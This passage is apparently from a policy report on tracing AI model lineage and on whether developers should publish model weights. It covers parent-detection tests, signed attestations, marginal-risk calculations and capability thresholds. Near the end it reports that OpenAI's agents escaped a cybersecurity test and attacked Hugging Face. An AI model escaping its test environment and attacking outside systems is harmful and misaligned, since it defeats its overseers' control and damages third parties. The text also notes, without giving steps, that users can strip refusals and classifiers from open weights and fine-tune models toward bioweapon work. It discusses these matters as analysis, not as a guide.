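Most of these scores are the same whether A is compared with B or B with A, so they can't show which model is the parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Witness Overlap* by adding a third model, a "witness" from the same family.

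Suppose a base model has two fine-tuned children. The directions from the base to the two children are almost unrelated because each child learned something different, so the cosine between those directions is close to 0. The directions from one child to the base and to the other child are similar, because moving towards the other child also means moving back towards the base. If both children moved the same distance from the base, at right angles to each other, the angle at each child is 45 degrees and its cosine is 0.71. To find the parent in a pair of models, Li and colleagues measure this cosine from each model, using the witness as the third point, and choose the model with the lower value.

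With one witness, the method was right for 95.3% of parent–child pairs in a collection of 176 language models from 16 families. An older rule, which picks the model with the smaller weights as the parent, was right for 76.9%. The method is less reliable when the child has changed much less than the witness. If the child has changed a tenth as much, the cosine at the child drops to about 0.10, and a slight similarity between the two updates can reverse the answer. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%.

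Li and colleagues treated uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face as the correct answers, although these tests are supposed to check those same unverified declarations. The labels are probably right, because most of the pairs consist of a well-known base model and a direct descendant. The method is less well tested on longer chains of descent, but it recovered the order in all five chains that the researchers built themselves.

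### How much a match proves

Even an accurate test produces false matches if an auditor runs it on enough models. If a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, an auditor who compares a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models should expect about ten false matches. If the pool also includes the true parent and the test finds it, there will be about eleven matches, each with roughly a 1 in 11 chance of being right. A match from such a search is a reason to look further. It is much stronger evidence when the auditor started with only one candidate, as Cursor's critics did after seeing a model name containing "kimi".

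The published error rates are too uncertain to remove this worry. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false matches in 107 attempts, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 2.8%. Thakur and Khoury also note that a threshold set from n independent models can guarantee a false-match rate no lower than 1 in n + 1. With seven unrelated models to compare with Llama 2, the best possible guarantee is 1 in 8, however wide the gap in scores.

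Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, judge all the candidates together instead of one at a time. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts, and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's.
2. Find the closest candidate, then shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance alone produces one that stands out as much.
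3. If that happens in no more than 5% of shuffles, move the candidate into the "provenance set" and repeat with those that remain.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

They prove that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. In one experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average. When they applied older tests to each candidate in turn, the number of false matches increased as the pool grew.

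The guarantee covers only the risk of missing a true ancestor, so a set that also includes a model that is not an ancestor still satisfies it. Qiu and colleagues found that larger pools are more likely to contain lookalikes from the same family. The procedure also cannot find a parent that is not in the pool. For an accusation of copying, the set is best used as a shortlist for closer examination.

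### Country of origin as a guide to risk

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that companies rarely keep records of how they alter models after download. Buyers and governments often judge a model by its publisher's country rather than its lineage. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports*, a study with researchers from VAIL, tested whether that works, using a free toolkit Cisco had released in April 2026. The toolkit first compares two models' configuration files and, if those are inconclusive, makes five comparisons of their weights. It leaves the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) out of the score because independent developers often reuse an existing one. Cisco reports that the toolkit misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs, all involving a drastically rebuilt model.

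The study compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen models. NVIDIA is American and Alibaba is Chinese, but NVIDIA documents that it built some Nemotron models on Qwen weights. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue but 20.9% of the closest matches to those Nemotron models. VAIL, which compares models' behaviour, found that Qwen models made up 28.1% of the closest matches, against a base rate of 14.9%. Nemotron models with other base models resembled Qwen less. Cisco concludes that publisher and country do not reliably predict a model's lineage.

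Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if buyers decide they need to inspect models more closely. The conclusion still holds, because NVIDIA's own documentation is enough to show that a model with an American label can be built on Chinese weights. The fingerprints add less evidence than the headline suggests, because around four in five of the closest matches in Cisco's catalogue were not Qwen models. A buyer therefore could not use this measure to identify the base of a single Nemotron model. The study also covers only one pair of model families, so it cannot show how often labels are misleading across the market.

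Country labels are useful because they show which company is accountable and which government can compel it. This matters a great deal for a hosted service, where the operator keeps control of the model. Sanctions and procurement rules also often apply to organisations directly, regardless of what is in their models. A country label is also much easier to check than a model's lineage.

The case for labels is weaker when a company downloads weights and runs them on its own servers. The remaining risk is mostly in the weights, and the label covers only the last organisation to work on them. As SecurityWeek points out, a US model could have inherited behaviour from a Chinese one, or the reverse. A buyer who goes by the label could reject a harmless model and accept a descendant of a model it meant to avoid. Checking the label of every ancestor helps, to the extent that records or tests can identify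 them. But even a full lineage is only a rough guide to risk, because further training may remove a parent's flaws.

### Signed files and attestation

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if developers published records that others could verify. The basic tool is a digital signature. The developer computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key that only the developer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. An attestation is a signed statement about the file, such as which data, code and settings were used to produce it.

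*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying each attestation to the file's hash, so that nobody can reuse it for a different file. A company would check the attestations automatically before letting a model into its systems, then admit, quarantine or block the model based on the result. For instance, it would quarantine an unsigned model in a format that can run hidden code on loading, until someone repackaged the model or supplied proof of its origin. The paper reports no results, so it isn't known how many harmless models the check would delay. The check also depends on developers signing their releases.

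A valid signature proves that a file is the one the key holder published. It does not prove that the model is safe, since a developer can unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off. It also does not prove that the model's stated history is true. A developer that copied a model can sign a statement that it trained the model from scratch, although the signature will make that statement hard to disown later.

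If a developer signs a statement naming a model's parent, a buyer can compare the model's weights with that parent's alone and avoid the false matches that come with searching thousands of candidates. If the weights don't match, either the claim is false or the developer changed the model drastically. A claim to have trained from scratch is much harder to check, because the buyer has to test every plausible parent, which again risks false matches.

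## The case for releasing weights by default

A developer that knows where its weights came from still has to decide who may obtain them. One option is to publish them unless there is strong evidence against doing so. AI Frontiers' guest essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) applies this rule to governments, arguing that they should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a release.

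Most advocates are arguing with governments, so they defend the freedom to publish weights and do not claim that every developer must. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". But the benefits advocates describe also matter to a developer deciding whether to release its own model's weights.

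### The advocates and their interests

According to Fortune (2026), Huang's post of 24 July 2026 was his first on X. In it he shared Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 organisations. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, though both sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Nvidia's customers include developers of closed models, but it also gains whenever another company starts running its own model and needs chips. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

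In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work now aims at "stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture", and that closed developers are lobbying to hold back open competitors. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI and runs AI Fund, which builds start-ups, so he benefits from cheap models.

In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, says the supporters of open models include investors protecting their companies and large firms that want the products people use alongside their own to become cheap. For Nvidia, AI models are such a product. Lambert's own reasons are mainly scientific, though he adds that open models offered him "a differentiated career path".

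Elizabeth Seger works at the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that does not sell models. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports her view that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. This view does not commit her to supporting the release of every model.

### Control of AI

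Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. If they all keep their weights private, everyone else has to rent AI on their terms. The companies can refuse a customer, forbid a use or raise the price, and a government with authority over them can order them to do so. Publishing weights can't be undone, which worries critics of open release. Advocates see this as its main attraction, because a developer that can withdraw access still has power over the people who use the model.

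AI Frontiers calls the alternative "digital feudalism". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, answers the objection that the people running the leading companies are responsible. He agrees that many of them are thoughtful but says that "good intentions are not a governance system". He objects less to any particular decision than to a company assuming it had the right to decide.

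Of all the arguments for open release, this one depends most on releasing the weights themselves. Under vetted access, the developer or a government still chooses who can use the model. A law could require hosted services to accept all customers, but users would then depend on the government to keep and enforce the law.

Public weights may not be enough, however. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that people also need computing power, further training and oversight, which only a few organisations can currently provide. It proposes public infrastructure to supply them. The supply of open models is also concentrated. Nagle and Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that companies had made every heavily used model in their data. These companies can stop publishing new weights, which would leave users with only the old ones.

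The movement also depends heavily on Nvidia. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) reports that when Huang resigned in November 2026, industry insiders feared the company's support for open weights would dwindle. He was back in less than two weeks (Combs, *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*, 2026). With Hugging Face, Nvidia would own the main site for sharing open models as well as making the chips that run many of them. Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. Users would have to trust a single company to keep that promise, and advocates want to avoid that kind of dependence.

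Kelkar (2026) warns in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users but freed developers instead. Open weights could likewise shift power from a few AI companies to the larger group of firms able to run and adapt models. This would spread control more widely, but most people would still be customers.

### Inspection and research

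The signatories of the open letter argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. With the weights, a researcher can study the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see what behavior the change brings out, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. This access also made possible the lineage tests that compare weights directly. Lambert's lecture lists OPT and several generations of both Llama and Qwen as open-weight models that researchers have used.

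Researchers can run most tests of how a model responds to requests through hosted access. A developer could also let approved researchers study the internals on its own servers, but it would choose the researchers and could end a project whose findings embarrassed it.

Some research requires training data as well as weights. A researcher usually has to see the data to learn why a model picked up a certain behaviour. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

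Advocates often compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose faults a large community finds and repairs. The comparison is weaker for weights because nobody can read them, see the mistake and submit a correction, as a programmer can with source code.

People use the access that open weights give them. By August 2025, AI Frontiers had counted over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. These figures show how much people modify open models, but they are a poor measure of the results' value, since a compressed copy that nobody uses counts the same as a model that helps doctors.

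### Privacy and independence

Gladstein, who trains activists at the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her requests and the authorities can demand them. She may also be unable to sign up, because paid services generally require a card from a bank they trust. She needs a model that runs on her own computer. Vetted access would put her at risk because she would have to identify herself.

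An ordinary company has more choice because, as Mozilla notes, closed providers routinely offer compliance with security and health-privacy standards, and agreements not to retain data. AI Frontiers dismisses such assurances as "parchment guarantees" because the customer cannot verify them, but many businesses rely on similar contracts for their email and accounts. Open weights protect privacy only when the user runs the model, because a company that hosts an open model can read its customers' requests just as OpenAI can. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need.

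Customers need open weights for protection against being cut off or charged more, but they don't need their own hardware. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first such rise for an open model. A customer who objected could look for another company hosting the same weights, whereas a customer of a closed model would have to change models. Brookings points out that running a model locally also protects against failures in the cloud or the connection to it.

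Governments make a similar argument. In a 2026 report from the Tony Blair Institute, a Ukrainian contributor says the country built its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". The licence still matters. Lambert notes that the terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely. The fourth generation has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

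### Lower costs

Any company with the hardware can host an open model, so hosts have to compete on price. Nagle and Yue measured the effect between May and September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI providers. Customers could get OpenAI's closed GPT-5 from two companies and the open DeepSeek-V3 from 16. Weighted by use, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, about 87% less. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of PhD-level science questions. Yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue.

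Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for a cheaper open model that scored higher on a benchmark. If they found one, they calculated spending as if all the closed model's use had moved to it. The median reduction in spending was 70.6%. Applying that reduction to an estimated 2025 market of $35.1 billion gives savings of $24.8 billion a year.

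In the reverse calculation, open models disappear and their users switch to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, which raises total spending by 1.0% to 3.5%, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. This is a better guide to what open models were actually saving people at the time. It may be too low, because it assumes that closed developers would not have raised their prices once the competition was gone.

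The $24.8 billion does not measure the value of releasing weights. Customers may have chosen closed models for qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, or because switching would have been expensive. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that some customers could also have saved money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model. Their data cover only about 1% of the market and leave out fine-tuned models and models that people run themselves, where the benefits of open weights might be larger. Nagle holds a position at the Linux Foundation, which signed the open letter.

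The figures are also out of date. Mozilla, another signatory, found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. Open models' price advantage was smaller among the best models, where the leading open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one.

A closed developer could try to create the same competition by licensing its model to several hosts. Nagle and Yue found five providers offering Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all five charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic was setting it. Low prices for use also do not explain who pays for training. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer, so developers must be counting on later gains. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*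 that if the accusations of distillation are true, closed developers have paid part of the training costs.

### Help for defenders

The signatories expect attackers to use advanced AI and conclude that defenders need models of comparable ability. Ng cites an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, after which the company analysed the logs with the open-weight GLM 5.2 because a closed model had refused to do so.

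Vetted access could provide much of this help. A security team that Anthropic has approved to use Mythos may well be better off than one with a weaker open model. But volunteers who maintain widely used software may never get approval, and approved teams still have to send sensitive logs to the developer. A team that wants to retrain a model on its own systems without showing them to anyone needs the weights. In April 2026, Lambert wrote in his newsletter *Interconnects* that relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure is "not a tenable equilibrium".

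### Misuse and the disputed facts

None of these advocates claims that public weights are harmless. The signatories concede "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. AI Frontiers accepts that the controls at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce risk. If necessary, it would have governments require leading developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with public institutes and document their decision. Ng wants models to refuse requests that are clearly criminal or that seek detailed instructions for harming people, though users can remove these refusals when the weights are public. Lambert thinks cyberattacks might be a "red line" beyond which releasing a model becomes morally grey.

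AI Frontiers and Lambert disagree about the most capable models. AI Frontiers opposes any policy of keeping open models less capable than closed ones. Lambert called it "a total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to match closed ones, because the delay gave people time to see dangers coming. By September 2026, Mozilla put the lag at about four months, so a developer that accepts Lambert's reasoning has less warning than he assumed.

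Release should be the default only if the added misuse is small compared with these benefits. Advocates argue that it is, partly because large models are still hard to run. Lambert estimated that the chips for a model the size of Mythos would cost around $10,000 a day. But that expense would also exclude the dissident and the volunteer programmer. If few people can run a leading model, publishing it does less harm but also less to spread power.

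Advocates also argue that attackers can already get most of what they need elsewhere. Princeton Engineering (2024) describes a review that found very little evidence that open language models could help bad actors more than closed models or tools without AI. In one case, the supposedly dangerous biological information was on Wikipedia. That conclusion was reasonable in 2024, but models have since become much better at hacking, and Lambert himself considers the threat to computer systems far more tangible than earlier fears.

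The case also assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Ng's example shows that an open model can help in an emergency, but testing the assumption would require comparing many attacks, including those on organisations that lack the staff to use a model for defence.

The argument about power depends less on these facts. Someone can expect public weights to cause some harm and still think it would be worse for a few companies or a government to decide who may use AI. That person would still need to say how much harm is too much. The open letter does not specify a level of risk at which a developer should keep its weights private.

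## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

A developer could also decide separately for each model whether to publish its weights, with no default either way. It would first assess the release's marginal risk, which is how much more harm is likely if it publishes the weights than if it does not. It would then publish if the benefits of doing so exceed that added risk.

### Six questions about a threat

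Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the method its current form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by adapting threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They wanted to explain why researchers studying the same danger kept reaching opposite conclusions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls an MIT study "a cautionary tale" of measuring the risk of open models without comparing it to anything.

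The framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and how.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Find out what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Estimate what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could build new defences against the addition.
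6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats in full. The first was the use of AI to find security flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

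The second threat was fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open models, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But an open model fine-tuned on pictures of a particular person lets even a novice make them easily. Developers of closed models can block such requests, whereas many open image models run on a phone or laptop, where nobody monitors their use. The researchers found a considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

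The finding on security flaws depends on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Anthropic's Mythos model casts doubt on that assumption, so a developer today would have to answer the fourth question again.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published studies of misuse against their steps and found six incomplete. They said the six are not enough on their own to show that open models increase the risk, though being incomplete does not make them wrong. The gaps in the studies do not show that the risk is low either.

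### The American government's conclusion in 2024

Five months later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same approach in a report on open weights, which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had requested. NTIA wrote the report after receiving 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and greater than with the weights already in public hands. It applies the same three comparisons to benefits.

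NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them and promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule out future ones. It wanted the government to choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator, and consider acting when one was crossed. One measure to watch was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

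NTIA based its conclusion on the evidence available in mid-2024, and acknowledged that this evidence offered little insight into later models. The agency also recognized that proof of a danger might arrive only after a model's release, when restricting the model would achieve little. The evidence has been slow to improve, and in 2026 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes the amount of risk that open-weight models add compared with closed ones as unclear.

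### The calculation

Kapoor and colleagues note that their framework gives no way to weigh risks against benefits and leaves out the cost of not releasing a model. A simple expression covers both:

R = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × sᵢ

Publish if B > R.

- R is the marginal risk of the release.
- i stands for one threat on the developer's list, and Σᵢ means adding up the results for all of them.
- pᵢ is the chance that threat i causes harm within a set period if the developer publishes the weights.
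- qᵢ is the chance of the same harm in the same period if it does not.
- sᵢ is the severity of that harm if it happens.
- B is the benefit that publishing adds over the same period, in the same unit as severity.

Existing defences lower both probabilities, and new ones that people are likely to build in response to the release lower pᵢ. A threat's contribution can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers. The sum leaves out threats that nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own framework.

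The expression uses the difference between the two chances, not the percentage increase in risk. To explain why, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Researchers have begun to estimate such numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk without AI from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for particular crimes, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, then estimates the risk again assuming every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The difference between the two estimates is the risk that AI as a whole adds. A developer weighing a single release needs a higher baseline, because qᵢ has to include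 the help attackers can already get from existing models.

### Two invented releases

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release the weights of two models. Model A is about as capable as models that anyone can already download, and Model B is much more capable. The developer considers only two threats over one year and, for simplicity, expresses all harm in dollars. All numbers in this example are made up.

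| Threat | Chance without release | Chance if A is released | Chance if B is released | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware shuts down a region's hospitals | 10% | 10.1% | 16% | $2 billion |
| Someone causes an engineered disease outbreak | 0.01% | 0.0101% | 0.05% | $500 billion |

For Model A, the hospital attack contributes 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million, and the outbreak contributes 0.000001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 million. The marginal risk is therefore $2.5 million. The benefits are also modest, because users already have similar models. If the benefits come to $20 million, the developer should publish.

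For Model B, the hospital attack contributes 0.06 × $2 billion, or $120 million, and the outbreak contributes 0.0004 × $500 billion, or $200 million, for a total of $320 million. Even if the benefits are as high as $250 million, the developer should keep the weights private.

The second answer is sensitive to the estimated chance of an outbreak. If that chance with Model B is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the outbreak contributes only $50 million, the marginal risk falls to $170 million, and the release passes. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a rare event that precisely, so the developer should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

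The assessment should also compare publication with alternatives other than secrecy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the alternative can be a restricted release, as long as the developer does not simply assume that its restrictions work. Suppose hosted access to Model B would bring $200 million in benefits and add $40 million in risk, for a net gain of $160 million. Publishing the weights would bring a net gain of $80 million on the optimistic estimate and a net loss of $70 million on the pessimistic one, so hosted access is better in both cases.

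### Small increases that compound

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of openness by marginal risk, the risk each release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presented this as one possible approach and raised the objection that the total risk from a series of releases can become unacceptable even if each adds an acceptable amount.

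Suppose expected harm starts at 100 units a year, and each of ten releases raises it by 5% over the level just before. It reaches 105 units after the first release, 110.25 after the second and about 163 (100 × 1.05¹⁰) after the tenth. That is a 63% rise, though no developer reported an increase of more than 5%. The tenth release adds about 7.8 units, compared with 5 for the first, but still counts as a 5% increase because the baseline has risen too.

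A blunter critique, *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that the number of developers matters. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. A developer can also pass the test despite adding a large amount of risk by splitting the increase across several releases. Four releases that each add 4.7% together raise the risk by 20%.

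These growth rates are illustrative, and risk can also fall between releases as people repair software and improve other defences. If defenders removed 5% of the risk after each of the ten releases, the total would end slightly below where it began. The objection shows that a developer who looks only at the risk added by the latest release would not notice if the total were growing, but it doesn't prove that the total is growing.

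One reply is to measure risk from a fixed point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The tenth release in the example would show a 63% increase over a fixed starting point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly calls it "a slippery slope" to judge open releases only against earlier open releases.

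The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose competitors are less careful, while a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". A fixed baseline also counts the effects of the first nine developers' releases against the tenth developer and doesn't show what the tenth release would change. The developer can avoid this by reporting both the risk measured against the fixed baseline and the risk its own release adds, which takes little extra work once it has either figure.

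A cumulative budget would cap the total increase in risk over the fixed baseline. If the cap were 25%, four of the 5% releases would fit, for a total of 21.6%, but a fifth would take the total to 27.6%. Developers would then have to wait until better defences brought the risk down. They would also have to share the budget, because ten developers who each allowed themselves a separate 25% could together multiply the risk by about nine. A regulator or an agreement between companies would have to divide it up. The Real AI's critique suggests a similar approach, a permitted rate of increase, but its author had not seen anyone propose it.

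Periodic review is easier because a developer can do it alone. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases in risk compound, and they ask developers to check regularly whether the cumulative trend warrants a different release threshold. But a review can change only future decisions, so the developer has to detect the trend before anyone releases a model that makes the total risk too high.

### Disputed baselines and rivals' releases

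A second objection is that developers can choose a convenient baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list options including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use these baselines inconsistently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier systems is often unclear. If it does, a company that has already raised the risk can treat the higher level as normal.

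Comparisons with competitors' models are the most problematic, since every developer can cite someone else's. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Meta's framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If that definition is read literally, two equally dangerous models could each escape it because the other exists, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

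A rival's equally capable model makes a new release harmless only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. They are concerned with companies that weaken their safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to publishing weights. For example, if the new model runs on a laptop and the rival's needs a data centre, the release reaches attackers who could not have used the rival's.

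Defenders of the method reply that judging a model without any comparison is harder. Williams and colleagues agree that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence. A tester can show that one model helps beginners more than another without knowing how many people want to carry out an attack. But the developer also needs an estimate of that number to calculate R, so test results alone are better for ranking models than for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

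Rivals' open-weight models are also easier to test than their closed ones, because anyone can download them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking before releasing it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, objects in *can open weight models ever be safe* that a developer who compares its model with existing ones is using "a moving target", without outside oversight. CFG's objection would be weaker if developers published their comparisons and let outsiders repeat them.

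The method's defenders can also limit which rival models count. NTIA's test includes only weights that are already widely available, so a developer could not justify its release by predicting someone else's. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards after a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than simply pointing to a competitor's release, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

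The Real AI objects on moral grounds to excusing one developer's recklessness by pointing to another's. It imagines a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding a second laboratory just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The calculation supports the same conclusion if the two laboratories' accidents are independent. Together they have a 1.99% chance of causing at least one pandemic in a month, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. Another developer's recklessness reduces the marginal risk only when it would have led to the same harm anyway, as when an attacker who cannot get one model would do equally well with another.

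## The case for withholding the weights of the most capable models

A developer who judges each release separately has to estimate how much it would change the likelihood of rare disasters. Some people think nobody can estimate this well enough for the most capable models, so they want a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability above which a model's weights stay private whatever the benefits of publishing them.

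Most advocates of withholding the weights of the most capable models accept open weights for less capable ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the company's position in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban would do little against terrorists because it would apply to legitimate American businesses, and terrorists are unlikely to be among them. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to go through mandatory safety tests before release.

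### The holders and their interests

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that sell closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

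Amodei replies that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". Anthropic's caution does cost it money. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that screening for biological weapons accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. But a company that bears such a cost also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear it.

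OpenAI's position is more mixed, since it signed the open letter defending open weights. The think tank CFG, which has no models to sell, also wants some weights kept private.

### Why tests may not be enough

The argument starts from the size of the possible harm. Suppose an engineered disease outbreak would cause $500 billion of damage, as in the invented example above. A release that brought $250 million in benefits would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of an outbreak by more than 1 in 2,000. No test of a model can measure a change that small. Amodei thinks a biological attack could kill millions of people, in which case even a smaller increase would outweigh the benefits.

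The risk is harder to accept because a developer can't correct a mistake after releasing the weights. Amodei accepts that users can trick any model into ignoring its training, so Anthropic also runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, and updates it regularly. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biosecurity, adds that this person can train the model on virology papers to make it better at work on biological weapons.

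Testing before release is therefore the only safeguard left, and it is better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. Testers who get a model to carry out an attack know that it can, but if they fail, someone with more skill or time may succeed. Further training can also make a model better at attacks than tests of the published version would show. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, yet the score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-defended software, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone with Z.ai's skill and computing power could have done something similar.

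Developers can misjudge even their own models. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded in *The Defender’s Window* (2026) that the company had underestimated how well its models could hack in the real world. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. A threshold worded this way puts the burden of proof on whoever says the model is safe.

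Proponents apply this argument only to capable models. Applied to every model, it would forbid all releases, because no test can prove a model harmless. If a model fails at the easy steps of making a weapon, testers can be fairly confident that it is too weak to help with one. They can be much less confident about a model that succeeds at most of the hard steps. Amodei trusts tests more than the argument suggests he should. He writes that whether open models are riskier should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

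### Why biology weighs more than hacking

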